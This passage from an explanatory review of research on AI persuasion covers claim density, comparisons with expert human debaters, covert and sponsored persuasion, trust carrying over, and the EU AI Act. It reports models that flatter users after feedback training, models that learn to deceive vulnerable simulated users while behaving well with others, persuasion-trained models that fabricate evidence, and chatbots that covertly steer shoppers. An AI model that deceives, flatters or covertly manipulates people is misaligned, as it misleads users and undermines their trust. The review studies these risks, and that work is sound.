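The gain from facts and evidence is measured against telling the model to be as persuasive as it could, which shifted opinion by 8.3 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade most, and used it to choose between replies. The gain from this method is for openly available models, and commercial ones gained only about 0.6 points. The gain from training on persuasive conversations was not statistically significant.

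The researchers tried eight sets of instructions, and the one that emphasized facts and evidence worked best. Two others did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a campaigning method based on respectful listening. If warmth were the main source of a model's influence, deep canvassing should have done better.

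The instructions that worked best also produced the most fact-checkable claims per conversation, a measure called *claim density* that counts true and false claims alike. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had fully trained themselves. However, Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the instructions but not the number of claims. A model that cites more evidence may also sound more expert, so these figures can't show whether the information or the impression of expertise persuaded people.

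The same methods tended to make models less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in only 62% of its claims when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making more claims, not the reason for the extra persuasion. Telling one model to make information up did not make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

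### Taking the facts away

A more direct test is to remove the evidence and measure how much persuasion is left. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) did this with 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person explained their belief, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with GPT-4 and then rated their confidence again. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

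| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed reliably from the standard one. Without evidence or reasoning, the model still said the theory was false and was as friendly as usual, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The model that was told to inform kept its facts but did much less to build rapport, and it was no less persuasive.

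These results favour information over warmth, but they don't rule out a substantial role for cues. Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. Removing the evidence also removed citations and any display of knowledge, so people may have thought less of the model as a source. A chatbot that keeps saying someone is wrong without explaining why is likely to seem less competent as well as less informative.

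The short replies also count against the idea that persuasion depends on the number of claims. They contained about half as many words and a third fewer claims, yet worked at least as well. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Costello and colleagues suggest that people need the right counterevidence rather than a lot of it. Their participants had explained their reasons beforehand, so the model could respond to those specific points.

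### AI against expert persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered seven studies published up to May 2025 and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. More recent models have been more persuasive than humans, including experts.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of their four experiments, a human or an AI model argued for one of ten UK policies, and the researchers instructed the AI to rely on information. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was human, so labels can't explain the results, although many people could probably guess.

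| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters were skilled, prepared and motivated. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind and read what the AI would have said instead. In a direct comparison, their improvement was 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (95% confidence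 interval −0.5 to 2.5).

The humans also did not make up the difference with rapport. They said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. This result gives no sign of a human advantage in warmth, though the persuaders chose their own approach and may have told stories when they had few facts to offer.

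### Slowing the AI down

The elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of the AI models to replies of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds.

The constraint made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive, leaving it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 or 7 points. One would expect this pattern if the constraint mainly reduced the information people received.

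Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density also closely tracked persuasion. A fitted line accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects (R² = 0.89). This figure doesn't apply to why any one person changed their mind, because averaging removes most of the differences between individuals.

But the constraint changed length and speed together. A long reply that appears instantly may make a model seem brilliant, whatever it contains, while a 90-second wait may make people lose interest. Separating these effects would take two more versions, one with long replies after a delay and one with short, instant replies. Length can also affect how people see a speaker's style. In the flood-budget experiment, warmth alone no longer made a significant difference once Yazan and colleagues accounted for the answers' length and readability.

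The tie suggests that the number of claims isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from about three to between four and five. They therefore matched the constrained AI with well under half as many claims, and in shorter conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims and included the constrained AI, humans came out 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. Perhaps the debaters chose better arguments, or people responded to something human in how they wrote.

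### Whether a long list of claims is a cue

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little to the effect. A longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a cue that the case is strong.

To illustrate the second possibility, suppose each claim about late meals has a 5% chance of changing a given listener's mind. With 12 claims, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With 37 it is 85%. Tripling the number of claims would then nearly double the number of people persuaded, even if the length of the list impressed nobody. The real AI's persuasiveness fell by less than this when its claims dropped from 37 to 12, but the calculation shows that the number of claims can affect persuasion without acting as a cue.

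Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). People could also barely tell when they were being misled, as the share of a persuader's claims that were false was nearly unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

However, someone can think carefully about a false claim. If a chatbot invents a trial in which late meals doubled the risk of diabetes, a listener who believes it has what looks like an excellent reason to eat earlier. The content of the message persuaded her, even though it was false. The finding is therefore better evidence of how well people can check facts than of whether they are using cues.

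Varying the strength of the arguments would be a better test. In Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment, adding weak arguments made a message more persuasive to uninvolved students but less persuasive to involved ones. If adding weak claims also made an AI more persuasive, that would be good evidence that people were responding to the number of claims. Neither of the two studies of claim density tested this.

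The AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). Kumkale and colleagues found that a speaker's credibility matters most to such people, so they may have been relying on cues. But people who know little also have more to learn from an information-dense conversation.

Another approach is to build a listener that can't respond to cues. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three policy proposals. The listener has goals, such as faster technological development, but doesn't know all of the proposals' effects. The listener will choose the persuader's proposal if told two particular facts, but will choose a different one if told everything. A good persuader therefore has to find out what the listener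 wants and already knows.

OpenAI's o3 model succeeded in 6% of games and human persuaders in 29% when the listener was a program that considered only its goals and the facts it had received. When the listeners were people, o3 succeeded in 51% and humans in 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model asked people almost no questions and gave them more than twice as many facts as human persuaders did. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same facts would have persuaded the program in only 2% of o3's games.

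People almost never made a choice that served their assigned goals worse than the program's choice would have, and in 19% of games they chose better. This is evidence against the idea that o3 overwhelmed them with facts they didn't need. The program also kept its original choice whenever two proposals looked equally good, while people may have gone along with the persuader. The experiment shows that a model can persuade people without working out what they need to know, but not that those people ignored the information.

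### Confident wording

Language models can also write very confidently, which may make them seem expert. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, had people take a quiz while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The human persuaders earned money for succeeding, and the quiz takers earned money for correct answers.

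People chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer humans argued for 59.9% of the time. The gap was widest for wrong answers, at 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. Claude also used more *maximizers*, words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that express total certainty, and people more often followed persuaders who used more of them.

Liu and colleagues estimated that maximizers accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's roughly 8-point advantage, and they were the only feature of its language with a statistically significant contribution. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but so imprecise that it could have been zero. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and humans only 14, so length may have mattered more than confidence. The researchers also didn't vary the wording themselves, so persuaders who used more maximizers may have differed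 in other ways.

Later evidence makes confident wording look less important. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek v3 used even more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments with debaters, the AI models used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders, and adjusting for this and other signs of conviction did not reduce the models' lead. Confidence may also matter more in a quiz than in a political discussion, because someone who has no idea which of two answers is right has little to go on except how sure the other person sounds.

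Quiz takers did respond to one kind of evidence about the source, Claude's earlier bad advice. Claude's lead over humans shrank by about a point with each question, mainly because people became less willing to follow it to wrong answers. After people had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. So people were judging whether Claude deserved their trust, and its confident manner didn't preserve that trust once they had noticed its bad advice.

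### When people know the purpose

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) gives the clearest sign that the source still matters. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that used the facts-and-evidence instructions from the 2025 experiments. The chatbot was the same for everyone and had no access to what participants had been told about it.

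The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. It shifted opinions by only 6.3 points among people who saw the label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. This last group also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

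The label probably had no effect because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. The instructions gave them new information, which halved the chatbot's influence. In the conspiracy experiment, by contrast, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds made no reliable difference. That experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and its notice was milder because it didn't reveal an attempt to hide anything.

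A chatbot that presents many facts can therefore still depend heavily on its credibility. Facts and trust depend on each other in Hahn, Harris and Corner's account, so someone who doesn't trust a chatbot has little reason to be persuaded by 37 claims she can't check. This may be why removing the facts and revealing the motive both reduced persuasion so much.

### How long the effects last

If AI persuasion relies on speaker cues more than human persuasion does, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that AI's effects will fade sooner. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 people answered.

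Among these people, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%. Hackenburg and colleagues had thought the AI's effect might fade faster, because its long, rapid messages gave people less chance to think of objections, but they found no sign that it did.

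This is only weak evidence against cues. If the initial effects are taken as exact, the intervals are consistent with the AI keeping 3% to 26% of its effect and the humans keeping 0% to 26%, so the AI's effect could have lasted better, equally well or worse. Human persuaders also use both arguments and cues, so comparing them with AI doesn't compare arguments with cues. And both groups lost most of their influence, though more of it would probably have lasted if people had thought the arguments through and adopted them.

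Other AI effects have faded less, though they were measured over shorter periods. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Costello and colleagues report almost no fading after two months in an earlier experiment on conspiracy theories. The results may differ because people keep hearing arguments on both sides of political issues, while few conspiracy believers hear a detailed reply to their own reasons. People may also hold opinions about policy less firmly, so those opinions return more easily to what they were.

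### From opinions to actions

Information seems to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

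In the second of two experiments, a conversation with the AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. The researchers tried eight strategies. Giving information about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting signatures, with an increase of 16.2 points. A combination of all the strategies got the most signatures, with an increase of 23.7 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones, also got more signatures than giving information.

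The versions of the conversation from which people said they learned more also tended to shift attitudes more, but they didn't tend to have higher signing rates. In the first experiment, across 15 versions, self-reported learning had a correlation of 0.87 with attitude change and −0.15 with signing. With so few versions and such similar signing rates, the study could easily have missed a modest link between learning and signing. The information strategy still worked well, so facts didn't put people off.

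A likely explanation is that the two outcomes involve different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. These supporters already agreed but may have needed a prompt to act. A request to make a plan is part of what the AI says and has little to do with how expert or likable it seems, so this pattern doesn't make speaker cues the explanation.

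A different kind of fact may work better. In the fourth experiment of the study that tested the debaters, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. It increased giving by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7, although neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. People rated the AI as more informative than the canvassers, but also as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these qualities raised the extra money.

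## The argument that AI could exploit speaker cues

Suppose a company that sells blood-sugar monitors also runs a health chatbot. The chatbot sounds like a kind doctor, remembers what people tell it and gives good answers about headaches and sleep. Then it tells a user that late meals are dangerous and that everyone should own a monitor. Its reasons are no better than a stranger's, but by now the user may not be examining them closely.

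The worry that AI systems could do this on a large scale rests on five premises:

1. Speaker cues change people's minds even when the reasons stay the same.
2. An AI system can display a cue without the quality that the cue normally indicates, and can appear as many speakers at once.
3. Training on users' feedback, or testing versions on audiences, can find the cues that work without anyone intending it.
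4. People who use a system for a long time come to trust it, and they extend that trust to new claims.
5. People and institutions will not correct for this.

If all five premises are true, AI systems could lead many people to beliefs and choices that the evidence doesn't support. Someone who set out to deceive people could do this even if premises 3 and 4 were false. Premise 3 matters because it means companies could cause the problem without intending harm, and premise 4 matters because it means the influence would be larger than anyone could tell from a single conversation.

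### Premise 1: cues work apart from content

Experiments on human speakers support this premise, though most of the effects are modest. When the message is the same, a credible source is about a third of a standard deviation more persuasive than a non-credible one.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came close to isolating the speaker cue for AI. They asked students questions about science, logic and probability, then selected the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). Some students then saw a single line in which an "LLM Assistant" stated that the wrong answer was correct. The line gave no reasons, but 17% of the students who saw it switched to the wrong answer, compared with about 3% expected by chance. Some may have assumed that researchers wouldn't show them a useless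 hint, in which case they were trusting the researchers as much as the AI.

Other students could discuss the question with the assistant for up to five minutes, and 42% of them switched. Most of the assistant's influence therefore came from the conversation, which added both arguments and more cues.

Speaker cues are still a concern even though facts also did more than rapport in the largest AI experiments, because those results are averages and some people are more at risk than others. Credibility matters most to people who have no opinion and know little about a subject, and people often consult a chatbot because they know little.

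Jones and colleagues also looked at which tactics were associated with successful persuasion across their four experiments. Flattery was the only tactic in the assistant's opening message that predicted whether it would persuade the person, even after they controlled for how the person had started the conversation. They did not assign flattery at random, so it may be a sign that the conversation was already going well.

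### Premise 2: AI can fake the cue and multiply the speakers

A physician's title normally means the speaker has trained for years, and a warm manner often means the speaker cares. A chatbot can imitate both after a line or two of instructions. Earlier sections described generated faces that look more trustworthy than real ones, synthetic voices that can sound equally sure of everything, and models that made more mistakes after training made them warmer.

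One AI system can also pose as many independent speakers. In the simple model of credibility used earlier, a speaker whose reliability r is only 0.2 should raise a listener's belief in a claim from 0.50 to 0.60. Five such speakers who reach the same view independently should raise it to 0.88, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. If one company runs all five, they count as one speaker and the belief should stop at 0.60, so a listener who thinks they are independent will be far too confident.

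*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) tested a small version of this with 480 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. An AI agent tried to persuade each person, in text, to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second agent called Yuu joined as a fellow listener and began by expressing doubt. In two of those groups, Yuu said halfway through that it was convinced, and in the other it expressed doubt to the end. Some participants first chatted with Yuu about exercise, sleep or cleaning.

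Among people who had made small talk with Yuu first, attitudes changed by 0.63 points more on a 5-point scale when Yuu gave in than when it held out. When Yuu gave in, attitudes also changed by 0.43 points more with the small talk than without it. Participants' acceptance of the advice jumped in the same turn as Yuu's did.

However, a convinced Yuu did not significantly outperform having no second agent. The reported differences imply that it did about 0.27 points better after small talk and 0.16 points worse without small talk. The only reliable effect of adding Yuu was to reduce attitude change by 0.36 points when Yuu remained unconvinced. Yuu's doubts were also objections to the advice, so participants in that group heard different arguments as well as a different verdict.

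Artificial supporters may therefore be less useful than they seem, at least when people know they are artificial. The interface introduced Yuu as a "dialogue agent", but a propagandist would present the extra speakers as people. Twenty apparent strangers who agree might have more influence than one cheerful dialogue agent, but Sasaki and Inaba did not test that.

Cues may also lose value as they become easier to produce. If every chatbot sounds like a kindly physician, people can no longer use that manner to tell good advisers from bad ones, and they have reason to ignore it. This protects them only once they have learned that the manner is uninformative, which depends on premise 5.

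### Premise 3: training can find effective cues by accident

Companies usually train chatbots partly on people's ratings, so that the kinds of answer people prefer become more common. If raters like a certain manner, the model will tend to acquire it, even if no one intended it to. According to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), raters scored more assertive answers as better, so training on their ratings could make models more assertive.

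In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021) predicted more broadly that companies with no wish to persuade anyone would train their systems on simple customer feedback. The resulting systems would tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions.

Something very similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. It had done well in most automated tests, and people who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers thought it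 felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that this version beat other candidates in the trial because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. It could win without anyone knowing that flattery was the reason.

The episode is also good evidence against the premise, because the correction was quick. Users complained about the crude flattery at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. But the company restored a March version that its chief executive had also described as too sycophantic, and it still had a commercial reason to please users. GPT-5, released in August, was less validating, and some users said they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the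 safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

Users may not complain about milder flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and that sycophancy raised people's trust in the models. A company has little to gain from removing flattery if it increases both trust and repeat visits.

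A trial can also miss harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else, so average satisfaction would still look good.

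Training a model to persuade makes the problem worse. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small language models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and another model played a juror. The prosecutors' only substantial reward was for making the juror more confident of guilt. When the juror started out 10% confident, training roughly doubled the average gain in confidence, from 37 or 49 percentage points to 86. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also became worse at recognising their own fabrications, so some of the falsehoods were probably errors that training had rewarded rather than deliberate lies.

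These experiments are limited as evidence about speaker cues because the simulated users and jurors were language models, and a tactic that works on them may not work on people. The prosecutors also learned mainly to invent evidence, distort it and press the juror to change its mind, which has little to do with charm. Sound tactics such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's confidence. Wei and colleagues got a much better balance by giving the models guidance and honest examples and penalising misconduct.

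Only some changes to a model make it try to persuade people more often. In *Emergent Persuasion* (2025), pushing a small model's internal activity towards traits such as sycophancy hardly increased its unprompted attempts at persuasion. Further training on harmless examples of persuasion did increase them, including on harmful topics.

The evidence therefore supports the premise well for flattery and somewhat less well for assertiveness. The premise is plausible for faces and voices, since companies already compare voices on real customers, as Hu and colleagues did with more than 120,000 calls.

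### Premise 4: long use builds trust that carries over

Barnes thought the main limit on human persuasion was time. Few people can spend hours a week talking to each person they want to influence, but partners and close friends do, and they probably shape opinions far more than any advertisement. AI systems could fill the same role without being superhumanly persuasive. She described two ways this might happen:

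- **A companion.** Someone talks as much as they like with an AI character designed for them. After some months, there is an even chance that they have an emotional bond with it and that it affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would. Whoever controls the character chooses the opinions.
- **An assistant.** Someone relies on an AI for everyday information and finds that it is right whenever they can check. There is an even chance that they then trust it above their friends on questions they can't check, and let it decide what news they see.

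Barnes gave each of these a 30% chance of becoming technically possible early enough to matter, meaning at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans. She gave a 15% chance to a much stronger persuader, an avatar that could get half of its listeners to trust it above all other sources even after a warning that it might lie. She called the numbers "very made-up". She also judged the whole problem perhaps a tenth as serious as the risk of AI systems that pursue their own goals.

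The assistant scenario depends on the user misjudging evidence. A chatbot's accuracy about train times and recipes is some reason to trust it on blood sugar, but a poor one if a company that sells glucose monitors has paid to influence its answers on that subject alone.

Jones and colleagues found that trust does carry over in this way, at least within a single session. Students discussed four questions with an assistant and learned the right answer after each. They then discussed the question they had been surest about, and the assistant always argued for a wrong answer. It talked 67% of students out of their correct answer if it had been right four times, compared with 21% if it had been wrong four times. In a later experiment with GPT-5, the success rate was 90% for an AI with a perfect record and 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the same difference in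 record hardly mattered (51% against 45%).

They did not find that trust grew. In the first conversation, GPT-5 won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and the rise to 90% after four good answers was not significant. People seem to start out trusting an AI adviser and to lose that trust when they see it fail. If so, someone who wanted to exploit them would not need to wait for months, but long use would also add less trust than Barnes feared.

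Five short conversations are a poor model of long-term use of an AI companion, though. The closest evidence comes from individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. In one case, ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a simulated reality. Such cases can't establish how common the problem is or how many of these people would have become ill anyway, but they involve the long hours, constant validation and eventual acceptance of strange claims that Barnes described.

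### Premise 5: people and institutions won't correct for it

In Jones and colleagues' experiment, half of the students never learned whether their answers were right. Among these students, the assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded 48% and the one that had been right four times persuaded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the assistant disagreed with these students on the earlier questions, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right, but only 48% of the time if it was wrong. They could often tell that a claim was doubtful, but they didn't conclude that the assistant was a bad adviser. Outside the laboratory, feedback on advice about diet, careers or politics often comes late or never.

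In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied whether shoppers notice that an AI is steering them. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used a search engine and others a chatbot based on one of five leading models. For each person, the researchers calculated what share of the books they named as promoted were in fact sponsored. The "detection" column gives the average of these shares, counting anyone who noticed no promotion as zero.

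| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time, so an AI trying to sell them roughly tripled the rate. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce it. The data are compatible with a drop of about 12 percentage points, so labels may help somewhat, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book. Concealment reduced the chatbot's success by a third and made its persuasion much harder to detect.

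The experiment is weaker evidence about speaker cues. Moving from a search engine to a polite chatbot made a significant difference only when the chatbot had something to sell. The tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, which are ways of selecting content. These tactics presumably work because people take the chatbot for an impartial guide, but the researchers did not vary how impartial it seemed.

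The choice also mattered little, since most people have no firm view about which unfamiliar novel to read. Participants were about equally willing to turn down a dollar and keep their book, whichever method had led them to it. When they learned what the chatbot had been doing, only about 5% switched to the money.

### Why people may be hard to fool

The strongest general case against the argument comes from research on *epistemic vigilance*, the mental abilities people use to avoid being misled. Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and colleagues introduced the term in 2010. Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) argues that if listeners were easy to deceive, speakers would have exploited them until listening no longer benefited the listener, and communication would have broken down. Mercier concludes that people must have evolved ways to compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the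 reasons for it and keep track of who is competent and well-meaning. He points out that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and argues that people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information.

Barnes raised a similar doubt about her own scenarios. She argued that our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so there shouldn't be many easy tricks left to find. She also noted that political canvassing has small effects and that the CIA's MKUltra programme, which looked for methods of mind control, had little success.

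She replied that this reasoning covers brief encounters with someone the listener has no reason to trust, and supports few conclusions about a companion of several months. One could add that vigilance developed among people who met repeatedly, had reputations to lose and could not easily change their face, voice or apparent profession. Only experiments can settle whether it works as well on a machine that can change all three.

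The results from Jones and colleagues fit half of Mercier's account, that people can defend what they know. Across the pooled experiments, an AI arguing for the truth had an estimated advantage of about 17 percentage points over one arguing for a falsehood when the listener had been 90% sure of the opposing answer, but only about 1 point when the listener had been 50% sure. The other half, that people can keep track of who is competent, held only when someone told them the right answers.

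A more practical objection is that a persuader first needs an audience. Simon argues that being persuasive is much easier than getting people's attention and changing views they already hold. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion would cost a political campaign $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That is cheaper, but not radically so, because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

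### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of a subtler attempt at persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot, recruited registered voters in three US states and paid them to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to groups.

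For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally. The other groups used an ordinary version of the chatbot. At the end, one of those groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same issue.

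Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.07), while the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the covert persuasion would have changed about 1% of votes and the overt conversation about 21%.

The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject, even though the researchers had chosen an issue with many openings and added economic news and suggested topics to create more. When the chatbot did raise the issue, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People with more openings for the subject received more than twice as many arguments as those with few, but were no more persuaded.

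The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The effects of AI persuasion fade, and Velez and colleagues measured the overt conversation's effect immediately, whereas some people had last seen a covert argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of actually receiving the arguments was 0.14 standard deviations. That is still less than half of 0.36, though these people may have differed from the rest.

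The experiment also bears on premise 4. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a 5-point scale during the first four weeks, so there was some trust to exploit. Participants who trusted the chatbot moved by 0.060 standard deviations and those who didn't by 0.021, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Twelve weeks of regular use did not make the chatbot anything like Barnes's trusted assistant.

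People dislike being targets of persuasion. This offers them some protection, though it seems to do so mainly by making them leave. Users of the covert version rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they did not use it significantly less during the study. People who had the overt conversation recognised its purpose far more clearly and still changed their minds. In everyday life, their dislike might have led them to avoid such a chatbot, but in the experiment they had a survey to finish.

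Velez and colleagues did not test speaker cues directly, because both versions of the chatbot had much the same manner and differed in the arguments they inserted. Their result does undermine the idea that a company could quietly change opinions on a subject its users seldom raise. In the book experiment, however, everyone had come for a recommendation, so the chatbot could try to persuade them in every conversation without changing the subject. The argument that AI could exploit speaker cues is therefore more convincing for advice that people ask for, about products, health or money, than for political views they weren't planning to discuss.

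### What the law forbids

The most relevant law is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the article as banning AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. A separate clause bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

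According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, the ban on manipulation applies only when a forbidden technique distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Lawyers disagree about whether the ban requires intent, which matters when a chatbot learns to use persuasive cues without anyone planning it. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the Commission's guidelines as requiring that a company mean to cause significant harm. That reading is hard to reconcile with the words "or the effect" in the article, and the Act's recitals state that no intention to cause harm is necessary. A company whose chatbot learned from user feedback to manipulate people may therefore still be breaking the ban, although it could argue that the word "purposefully" excludes unplanned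 manipulation.

Ordinary charm almost certainly falls outside the ban. The guidelines exempt "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects people's autonomy, and a friendly tone seldom causes significant harm by itself. False expertise is more likely to be banned because it is deceptive, but it must also distort a decision and threaten serious harm. A chatbot that posed as a physician and talked a diabetic out of taking insulin would probably break the law, but one that used the same pose to sell someone an unnecessary monitor probably would not, at least under Article 5.

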